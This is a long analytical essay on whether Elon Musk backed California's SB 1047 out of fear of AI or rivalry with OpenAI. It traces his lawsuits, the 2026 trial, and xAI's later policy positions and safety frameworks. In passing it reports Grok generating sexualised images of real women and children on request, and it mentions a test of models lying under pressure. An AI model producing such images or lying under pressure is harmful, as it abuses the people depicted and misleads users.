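This view fits the evidence up to August 2024 better than the idea that fear alone guided Musk, but it would also have fitted almost anything else he did. If he had opposed SB 1047, his defenders could have said just as confidently that he feared AI but had not thought the matter through. Testing the view requires knowing which of his aims prevailed when they conflicted. Before SB 1047 he had seldom had to choose between them, because his earlier appeals for regulation were not tied to a bill close to becoming law.

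## The case that Musk acted against OpenAI and other rivals

When Musk endorsed SB 1047, he was competing with OpenAI and suing it. He had filed his latest lawsuit three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had come out against the bill five days earlier. The investors who accused him of self-interest that August mostly talked about Texas and data centres, but his dispute with OpenAI is a stronger reason to suspect him of it. If he wanted to hurt OpenAI, he could support a bill that the company opposed and eminent scientists defended, without contradicting anything he had said about AI.

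### From co-founder to plaintiff

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2017 the founders considered adding a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan that would have given Musk a majority stake and four of the 12 board seats, with one seat each for Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk later testified that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. The other founders had doubts, the plan failed, and he left the board in 2018.

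Musk still wanted to compete with Google. *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*, an entry in a live report on the 2026 trial, mentions an email in which he wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind. He decided to compete through Tesla instead, and in 2023 he founded xAI.

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 29 February 2024 in a California state court, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit mission he had paid for. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) dates the suit to March, possibly because the news broke on 1 March. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August. In November xAI joined him as a plaintiff, and they added antitrust claims.

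In February 2025, while suing OpenAI, Musk also led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of the company, and its board refused. In March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Fidelity's *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift* quotes OpenAI as saying that Musk had been trying to slow it down "for his personal benefit".

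The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was unanimous but only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on Musk's allegations.

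OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless claimed that the verdict confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported. The verdict did not confirm this, because missing a deadline does not show that a plaintiff is insincere.

Musk announced an appeal but had not filed one by mid-August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The court had not yet entered a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He and xAI still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by limiting OpenAI investors' freedom to fund rivals. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for more argument instead of dismissing them. In July she appointed a mediator. OpenAI has filed counterclaims for unfair competition and interference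 with its business, which Musk and xAI deny.

Musk's companies have brought two other cases:

- In August 2025 X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's iPhone software. Apple settled in September 2026, and the court has set a jury trial against OpenAI for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).
- xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported.

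By 2026 Musk was fighting OpenAI as a business competitor. The later lawsuits are weaker evidence of what he wanted in August 2024, when his only pending suit against OpenAI concerned its non-profit mission.

### What came out at the trial

Savitt did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that Musk was at least as interested as OpenAI's team in profiting from it, and implied that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge.

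The 2017 plan is the best evidence that Musk acted against his rivals. He was willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI that he would have controlled, but he later sued over one that he did not. This shows that he wanted control, but not whether he wanted it for profit or for safety, since someone who trusted only himself with a dangerous technology would have done the same. Altman's side faced the same suspicion. ABC News reported that each side told the court the other had tried to control the technology.

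Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and, when Savitt asked, agreed that xAI had that risk too. Savitt also asked why he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause without disclosing that he was setting up xAI. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

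That is a poor answer, because readers of a letter asking other laboratories to stop would have wanted to know that one of its best-known signatories was starting his own. The letter is the closest precedent for reading Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 as a move against rivals. But the bill, unlike the pause, would have bound xAI, and Musk said so publicly.

When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. He then joked about the term "safety card", an informal name for a developer's report on a model's risks and test results. SB 1047 largely concerned such tests and documents. If Musk had supported the bill because he cared about testing, he might have shown more interest in how OpenAI tested its models, although a witness under hostile questioning does not always show what he knows.

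SFist described private texts from early 2025 in which Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were "apparently conspiring against OpenAI". Musk was then starting his cost-cutting work for the Trump administration. OpenAI offered other messages from Musk to prove that he was suing "to attack a competitor and its principals". Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit them because OpenAI should have offered them during Musk's testimony, according to KEYT.

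Musk's offer to buy OpenAI also became an issue. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that his lawyers opened the door to evidence about the offer by failing to object to a document. A competitor would have had obvious commercial reasons to make the offer, but a founder who wanted his charity back would also have had reason to make it.

Musk asked the court to award the damages, more than $100 billion, to OpenAI's non-profit arm rather than to himself, which is evidence against simple greed. It is much weaker evidence against rivalry, because he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring. Those changes would have badly damaged xAI's main competitor whoever received the money.

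The trial evidence makes it more believable that Musk would use a public cause against OpenAI. But nearly all of it concerns his lawsuit, and none of the testimony or messages described here mentions SB 1047. Connecting his hostility to the endorsement requires showing that the bill would have helped him.

### How the bill could have helped xAI

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs", in which a company profits from something that raises its own costs because it raises its competitors' costs by more. xAI could therefore have gained from the bill even though, as some of Musk's defenders pointed out, the bill would have applied to xAI too. For that to happen, the bill would have had to raise costs more for OpenAI and other rivals than for xAI.

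**Slowing the leaders.** At the trial Musk testified that xAI would probably not be the first company to build artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leaders to slow down. But a law that delays everyone equally leaves the distance between them the same. Suppose that OpenAI is six months ahead, and that the bill adds one month to its next release and three months to xAI's, because xAI has to set up its testing from scratch. OpenAI's lead becomes

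6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months.

The lead would shrink only if the bill delayed OpenAI for longer than xAI. That could happen, because the company in front meets each new danger first. If OpenAI needed four months to make a dangerous new capability safe, and xAI could then copy its published methods in two, the lead would fall to

6 + 2 − 4 = 4 months.

This is the most plausible way the bill could have helped xAI catch up. But it depends on an unknown danger appearing at a convenient time and on OpenAI publishing enough to copy, although the bill allowed developers to redact their protocols. The delay from setting up a testing programme, which would have affected xAI most, was much easier to foresee in August 2024.

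A delay in releasing new models might also have cost OpenAI more revenue each month than xAI, because OpenAI had far more paying customers. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, while xAI needed a better one to attract customers.

**Burdening smaller companies.** Paul theorized that Musk had finished his data centre and wanted to keep others out. Compliance does burden smaller developers more, because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the model. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that trained one covered model a year would pay about 3 percent more for a $640 million model but 20 percent more for a $100 million one.

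This could have discouraged a few well-funded newcomers, but not the many startups below the bill's cost threshold. Keeping newcomers out also would not have let xAI charge more, as Paul expected, because its customers could still go to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those companies had more customers to protect and would have gained more from the barrier.

The bill might also have persuaded Meta to stop publishing its best models, which would have removed a free alternative to Grok. But again, the companies that sold the most AI would have gained the most, and xAI would have lost access to models that Reddy believed had helped it catch up.

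The bill's whistleblower rules could have hurt OpenAI more than xAI. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers had left that year and criticised it publicly. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his shares to avoid signing a strict confidentiality agreement. On the day of Musk's post, he told Hetzner that nearly half of the company's AI governance staff had left. xAI was younger and smaller and had fewer former employees who might talk.

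Musk could not have used these rules directly, because employees would have taken their warnings to state officials rather than to competitors. A damaging investigation of OpenAI would still have helped him in public and perhaps in his lawsuit. But the bill would have exposed xAI to the same kind of investigation, and xAI had no safety plan to show investigators. Musk had reason to fear such scrutiny at his own trial, where he tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of evidence, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

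Musk could have gained from the endorsement by embarrassing OpenAI, even if the bill failed. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models, but OpenAI opposed this much milder state bill. By endorsing it, Musk could appear more responsible while giving up almost nothing. This motive fits the timing and does not depend on how the law would have affected xAI.

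The claim that Musk was acting against OpenAI does not fit what he wrote. Neither of his two posts about the bill mentioned the company, though they gave him an easy chance to shame it over SB 1047. He was usually open in his criticism of OpenAI. In March 2024, he had offered to drop his lawsuit against the company if it renamed itself "ClosedAI".

OpenAI and Anthropic sent their letters on 21 August because the legislature was about to vote on the bill, and Musk had the same reason to endorse it on 26 August. The timing is therefore weaker evidence that he was acting against rivals than it seems.

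### What the bill would have meant for each company

The bill would have imposed nearly the same duties on all five leading developers, so their relative gains and losses depended largely on how soon it would cover their models and how much safety work they had already done. In August 2024 their positions were as follows:

| Company | Position on the bill | Was its next large model likely to be covered? | Published safety plan |
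|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Yes | Since December 2023 |
| Google | Opposed | Yes | Since May 2024 |
| Meta | Opposed | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour | Probably | Since September 2023 |
| xAI | None as a company, but Musk in favour | Yes | None |

Meta would have had the hardest task, because it published its models' weights. Like xAI, it had no published plan, but it had tested whether its latest model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and described the tests in a long technical paper. xAI had published much less safety work than any of the others.

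Musk almost certainly expected the bill to cover xAI. In July 2024 he announced that the company would train Grok 3 on 100,000 H100 chips, enough to pass both of the bill's thresholds in about a month. He could also expect the bill to cover his competitors. Zuckerberg told investors on 31 July that Llama 4, Meta's next family of models, would probably need almost ten times as much computing power as Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so ten times that would be well above the bill's computing threshold of 10^26.

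Not all of these expectations came true. Anthropic's next major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in the same month as Grok 3, and the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that it had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. Meta's largest Llama 4 model had 288 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text), and Meta trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the two figures together and then by six:

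6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is about half the threshold. xAI would therefore have been among the first companies to reach the size the bill regulated, along with OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 was probably also large enough. Musk could not have known this in August 2024, but it shows how risky it would have been to use the bill against competitors.

xAI could have afforded to catch up on safety work, but OpenAI and Google would still have had less of it to do.

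### The charge of regulatory capture

The market leaders' opposition to SB 1047 makes it unlikely that the bill would have favored them, but it does not rule out that Musk wanted to hurt OpenAI, since he would then have looked for a bill that OpenAI opposed. A critic therefore cannot easily argue both that SB 1047 would have protected the big companies and that Musk supported it to harm them.

OpenAI's opposition shows that it expected to be worse off under the bill, but not that it expected to lose more than xAI. OpenAI criticised no particular provision in its letter, so Musk's critics would need other evidence that the bill favoured xAI.

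### OpenAI's claims about Encode

In 2025 OpenAI raised the possibility that Musk was behind some of its critics, including one of SB 1047's sponsors. That sponsor, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), had filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups.

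Calvin described the episode on X in October 2025. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group had not communicated with him about its work. He also objected to OpenAI demanding his private messages about SB 53 while the legislature was considering the bill, and accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had quickly sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with Musk.

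OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode's funding, since a party to a lawsuit may want to know whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent support. It had less reason to ask about SB 53, which was unrelated to Musk's claims. OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk funded or directed Encode. The brief shows that Encode and Musk both objected to the restructuring, but so did many other people.

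The dispute is also weak evidence about SB 1047. Encode was sponsoring the bill months before Musk endorsed it, and filed its brief four months after the endorsement. If Musk had secretly funded the group in early 2024, the endorsement would look like part of a longer campaign against OpenAI. Without evidence of such funding, Hendrycks is still the documented link between Musk and the bill.

### How interest and belief can coincide

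In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle argued that a law often passes when some people support it on principle and others profit from it. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Musk could have supported SB 1047 for both reasons, on principle and to gain an advantage over rivals such as OpenAI.

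Musk could have sincerely believed both that AI was dangerous and that OpenAI was the wrong company to build it. If so, he would have seen restraining OpenAI as a way to make AI safer, and would not have felt he was choosing between his principles and his own advantage. His grudge may also have affected his judgement without his noticing. People find it easier to believe in a danger when a competitor is causing it, though Musk had believed AI was dangerous since before OpenAI existed.

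To separate the motives, one has to find situations in which they would lead him to act differently:

| Situation | If he mainly feared AI | If he mainly wanted to restrain rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A safety law would cost xAI more than OpenAI | He would usually support it | He would usually oppose it |
| OpenAI supports a useful safety law | He would support it too | He would lose interest or oppose it |
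| No law requires xAI to test its models | xAI would still test them carefully | xAI would do little beyond what helped its business |
| xAI takes the lead | He would still want strict rules | He would want weaker rules, or rules that protected its lead |

Each test has weaknesses, because someone who feared AI could still oppose a badly written law, and someone who cared only about profit could test AI models carefully to avoid lawsuits. But if Musk acted the same way in several of these situations, that would be better evidence than anything he wrote in August 2024.

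SB 1047 was an imperfect version of the test in the first row. xAI had more safety work to catch up on than OpenAI or Google, so a purely commercial adviser would probably have told Musk to stay silent. His endorsement therefore counts as evidence of sincerity, but only to the extent that he had considered the cost of compliance. He may not have done so, or may have assumed that xAI could do the minimum and pay a modest fine if necessary. Private messages about the bill from that August could settle the matter, but none have become public.

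## What Musk and xAI did when later AI rules came up

Musk's conduct after August 2024 is the best remaining test of why he endorsed SB 1047. If he acted out of conviction, he would support similar rules even when they bound xAI and gave it no advantage over OpenAI, but if he acted out of rivalry, he would support only rules that hurt his competitors more than xAI.

The fairest test of Musk's sincerity in 2024 is how he and xAI responded to later rules against catastrophic harm. xAI's objections to laws about copyright or hiring are weak evidence, because someone can dislike those laws and still fear that AI will help terrorists build weapons.

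Musk's circumstances also changed. He worked for President Trump in early 2025, xAI merged with X that March, and SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, though it still used the name xAI in its 2026 safety framework and lawsuits. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk plans to rename it again because Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

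### Federal rules and Musk's months in government

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and put Musk in charge of cutting government costs. The order had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. It applied to both OpenAI and xAI, and Musk is not known to have objected publicly to the repeal.

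A clearer test came in May, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The ban would have blocked any successor to SB 1047. The House passed the bill on 22 May, about a week before Musk left the government. In June he repeatedly attacked the bill over spending and debt, so he could easily have added the ban to his complaints. *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a survey of company positions that the Future of Life Institute published in November, lists no public stance by xAI on federal attempts to override state AI laws.

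The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. According to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), senators had discussed shortening it to five years and tying it to federal funding as a compromise. Nobody needed Musk's help by the time of the vote, but the outcome was still uncertain in early June.

Musk's silence fits neither reading well. If he had wanted California to pass SB 1047, he had good reason to defend the right of states to pass such laws. He also had a reason if he wanted to embarrass OpenAI, which supported a federal override. Perhaps he cared more about the budget, or did not want another quarrel with the administration over a provision that was going to fail anyway.

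### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 was the closest successor to SB 1047. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters. The Future of Life Institute found no public stance by xAI on SB 53 or on New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December.

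The institute's survey is incomplete, since it also lists no stance by xAI on the European Union's AI Act, which xAI had publicly criticised in July. But an endorsement of SB 53 by Musk would have made headlines, as his endorsement of SB 1047 did, and there is no trace of one.

Musk's silence on the later bills counts against the view that he endorsed SB 1047 out of conviction. SB 53 asked less of xAI than SB 1047 would have, so someone who had supported the stricter bill as "a tough call" should have found the milder one easy to support. He may have thought SB 53 too weak to matter, or seen no need to speak because it faced less opposition. His quarrel with Newsom the previous summer may also have discouraged him. These reasons could explain his silence on one bill, but they are less convincing for two bills in two states.

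Rivalry is a simpler explanation for the silence. Neither law gave xAI an advantage over OpenAI or Google, which were further ahead on safety work. Musk also had less reason to target OpenAI than in 2024, because it had not campaigned openly against SB 53. Still, people stay silent for many reasons, so the evidence is weak.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. To help them comply, 13 independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice. As the European Commission explains, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code get more legal certainty about whether they comply with the Act.

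On 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach.

xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter is the best evidence since the SB 1047 post that Musk supports AI safety rules out of conviction. The chapter deals with catastrophic harm, it applied to xAI, and it gave xAI no advantage over OpenAI, which signed the whole code. xAI could also have refused to sign any of it, as Meta did.

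The act's safety duties bind xAI whether or not it signs, so signing may have been the easiest way to show compliance. But the same reasoning applied to the other two chapters, which xAI did not sign, giving up the legal certainty they offered. It evidently found safety duties easier to accept than duties to disclose how it builds its models. That could be because Musk cares about safety or because xAI's training data is commercially valuable. The company's next move suggested that the second was at least part of the reason.

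### The lawsuits against California and Colorado

California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed the same month he vetoed SB 1047, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because competitors can't see them.

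On 16 January xAI asked the court to block the law while the case continued. It argued that AB 2013 was too vague, took its property without compensation and would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. Brittain (2026) reported that Judge Bernal refused the request in early March because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of more transparency, which it summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

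AB 2013 does not address catastrophic harm, so Musk could oppose it and still sincerely want safety tests. The suit is in some tension with his 2023 demand that insight come before oversight, since xAI was fighting a law meant to give outsiders some insight. It also does not look like an attack on competitors, because OpenAI and Google will no longer have to describe their data if xAI wins. The company was protecting itself, which it would probably have done whichever explanation of his SB 1047 endorsement is right.

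In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 24 April the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination that served diversity.

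Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, described the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit as part of a longer campaign by the Trump administration against state AI rules. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a pause in enforcement and a compromise bill that drops the mandatory bias audits. If xAI won, its competitors would again benefit as much as xAI.

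In 2024 Musk wanted a state to regulate AI, while OpenAI asked for federal rules. Two years later xAI was fighting Colorado's AI law in court alongside the federal government. These positions are consistent, because the law he supported and the laws he fought deal with different harms. But a court victory against Colorado could make it easier to challenge other state AI laws, perhaps including those on catastrophic risk. Someone who valued such laws highly would have had to weigh that danger before suing.

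In the same week that xAI sued over AB 2013, it published a safety framework that it described as complying with SB 53. xAI is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### xAI's safety framework

At the Seoul summit in 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The document it published on 10 February was only a draft, and the company expected to apply it solely to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). The draft therefore did not cover Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. The company planned to publish an update within three months, but the next version is dated 20 August, more than three months late (xAI, 2025).

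xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish with a major model. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. Both worked for competitors that had also published some reports late. But the criticism was accurate, and xAI effectively conceded it by publishing a report on Grok 4 in August.

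Just after Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had already violated its new framework. Such a violation had no legal consequences at the time, but since January 2026 a company can be fined for one under SB 53.

xAI (2025) updated the framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. It covers malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI that its developer can no longer direct. Both concern catastrophic harm. The company set two numerical limits for releasing a system:

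- The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

These limits are easier to meet than they may appear. Suppose that a system answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions and that a malicious user asks 20 of them. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is

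1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

The limit would not stop a patient person from collecting pieces of information, although one answer is far from enough to build a weapon and a real user who kept asking might attract attention. The limit on dishonesty is even looser, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 tests would pass.

The framework also lists the specific steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's filters are meant to block, and it allows employees to report violations anonymously. For cyberattacks, xAI relied mainly on training its models to refuse, because outside assessments had found the models less capable than a human professional. Hendrycks, Musk's adviser on SB 1047, helped develop MASK and another of the tests xAI uses, so he seems to have influenced the company's practice as well as its politics.

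xAI (2026) replaced this version on 30 June 2026 with one built on the European safety chapter. It now covers four dangers, including large-scale manipulation of people, and plans a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. The company promises to develop and release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. But xAI makes that judgement itself, and the two numerical limits have disappeared from the passage on which risks it will accept.

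A company that feared catastrophe would have done much of this earlier. xAI missed its own deadline, released a major model without a report, and completed its most detailed plans when California and the European Union required or encouraged them. If the rivalry reading is right, this is roughly how a company left to itself would behave. In xAI's defence, it was young and behind its rivals, and even a worried founder can convince himself that safety work can wait until the models are more dangerous.

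Outside reviewers gave xAI poor marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute, which uses a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety, is unlikely to be hostile to Musk, since he has donated to it. In December 2025 xAI ranked fourth of eight companies, with a grade in the D range, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2026 it had fallen to seventh, with a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave every company outside the top three an F for existential safety, so xAI's failure in that category was common.

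According to Axios, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. xAI was not accused of this. Companies also earn higher grades for disclosure, so one that tests its models but publishes little will score badly. The grades suggest that xAI did less than its competitors, but they are weaker evidence that it did nothing.

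### Grok's sexualised images

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026 the company limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which critics thought wholly inadequate. About five days later it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. Bonta, whom xAI was already suing over AB 2013, opened an investigation. The British government threatened action against X, and Musk accused it of wanting an excuse for censorship.

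None of this met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. Musk could have sincerely feared human extinction even if he paid little attention to the abuse of women on his own network.

The episode is still relevant to how xAI handles foreseeable dangers. Companies had known for years that people would use image tools to make fake nudes, and other developers had built filters against it. xAI strengthened its safeguards only after a public outcry, and its first measure kept the tool available to paying users. xAI might also react late to a more serious danger, though the filters in its framework suggest that it takes biological weapons more seriously than sexual images.

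### What Musk said about slowing AI in 2026

Musk kept describing AI in dramatic terms. On 29 May he wrote that it was advancing "much faster than almost anyone realizes", according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Warns AI Advancing Far Faster Than Most Realize* (2026). In August he argued that his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his reasoning impossible to follow, but Musk had used the same argument to justify xAI from the start.

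On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities until safety work can catch up. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies, and eventually a global agreement. Musk replied, "Dario is right," without promising anything. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

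Grech (2026) argued in *Dario Is Right* that Musk had given up nothing by saying the three words. Within two days Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down and called the concern behind it a "sick conspiracy". Grech wrote that, by 17 September, neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had just taken. Musk had also avoided arguing with Trump's allies about AI rules in 2025, even while he attacked their budget.

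Musk's reply could reflect either conviction or self-interest. He might have agreed with Amodei because he feared AI, or because his company was behind and a slowdown might give it time to catch up. The 2023 letter calling for a pause is ambiguous in the same way. Altman also supported the cause Musk endorsed, so Musk was not using it to make OpenAI look irresponsible, which slightly favours conviction.

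Musk has attacked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in public, but he also does business with the company. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented computing power from SpaceX in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month once the service was running fully. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filings that the total could reach $120.5 billion. Anthropic provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

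Musk is supplying one of his strongest competitors with some 325,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to hold back every competitor. It fits better with a particular hostility to OpenAI, whose main rival now has more computing power. It also weakens his agreement with Amodei, because SpaceX earns about $15 billion a year by helping a frontier developer train and run its models, and Musk has not offered to give up any of that money to slow the field down.

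### The White House accord and the midterm elections

On 29 September Musk signed the Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI at the White House, together with Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

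Like SB 1047, the accord provides for an outside auditor and aims to prevent catastrophic harm. But it is voluntary, and Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) noted that it has no sanctions. Signing it carried little risk for Musk, while refusing would have made xAI the only invited company to stay out, in front of a president whose goodwill mattered to all of Musk's businesses. That afternoon Musk told reporters that the most likely result of AI was an age of abundance.

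The signature fits both readings for now, and will be better evidence once it is clear whether xAI hires an auditor and what it lets the auditor see. Musk did at least join the same commitments as OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, he had taken to court that spring.

In November, Democrats made large gains in the congressional elections. Musk had been one of the Republicans' biggest donors, giving about $250 million according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026), which relied on NBC News, or almost $500 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). He later told the New York Times that he felt "foolish" about it. As in 2024, he had plenty of reasons other than AI to prefer Republicans, but he had funded the party of a president who had just dismissed the need for AI rules.

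When Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Musk answered, "It's a Brave New World." Rediff quoted the reply but included no explanation from him. He could have meant it as approval, mockery or a remark on the election. He had signed a letter asking for such a pause in 2023, so a supporter of the idea might have expected a clearer answer.

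Democrats plan to propose laws on independent AI testing and corporate liability when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Reuters, which IBTimes UK cited. Such laws would be closer to SB 1047 than anything on which Musk has had to take a position since 2024. His record up to November 2026 is as follows:

| Act | About catastrophic harm? | What it cost xAI | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
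| No known objection to the repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Rivalry, weakly |
| No stance on the ban on state AI laws, mid-2025 | Partly | Nothing | Neither |
| No stance on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Rivalry, weakly |
| Signing the European safety chapter, July 2025 | Yes | Some compliance work, much of it already required | Conviction, weakly |
| Refusing the other two chapters | No | Some legal certainty | **Fits both** |
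| Late framework, and Grok 4 released without a safety report, 2025 | Yes | Criticism, but it saved time and work | Rivalry |
| Frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026 | Yes | Staff time and limits on releases | **Fits both**, since law was pushing xAI the same way |
| Suing over AB 2013, December 2025 | No | Legal fees | **Fits both** |
| Slow response to Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | No | An investigation and public anger | Rivalry, very weakly |
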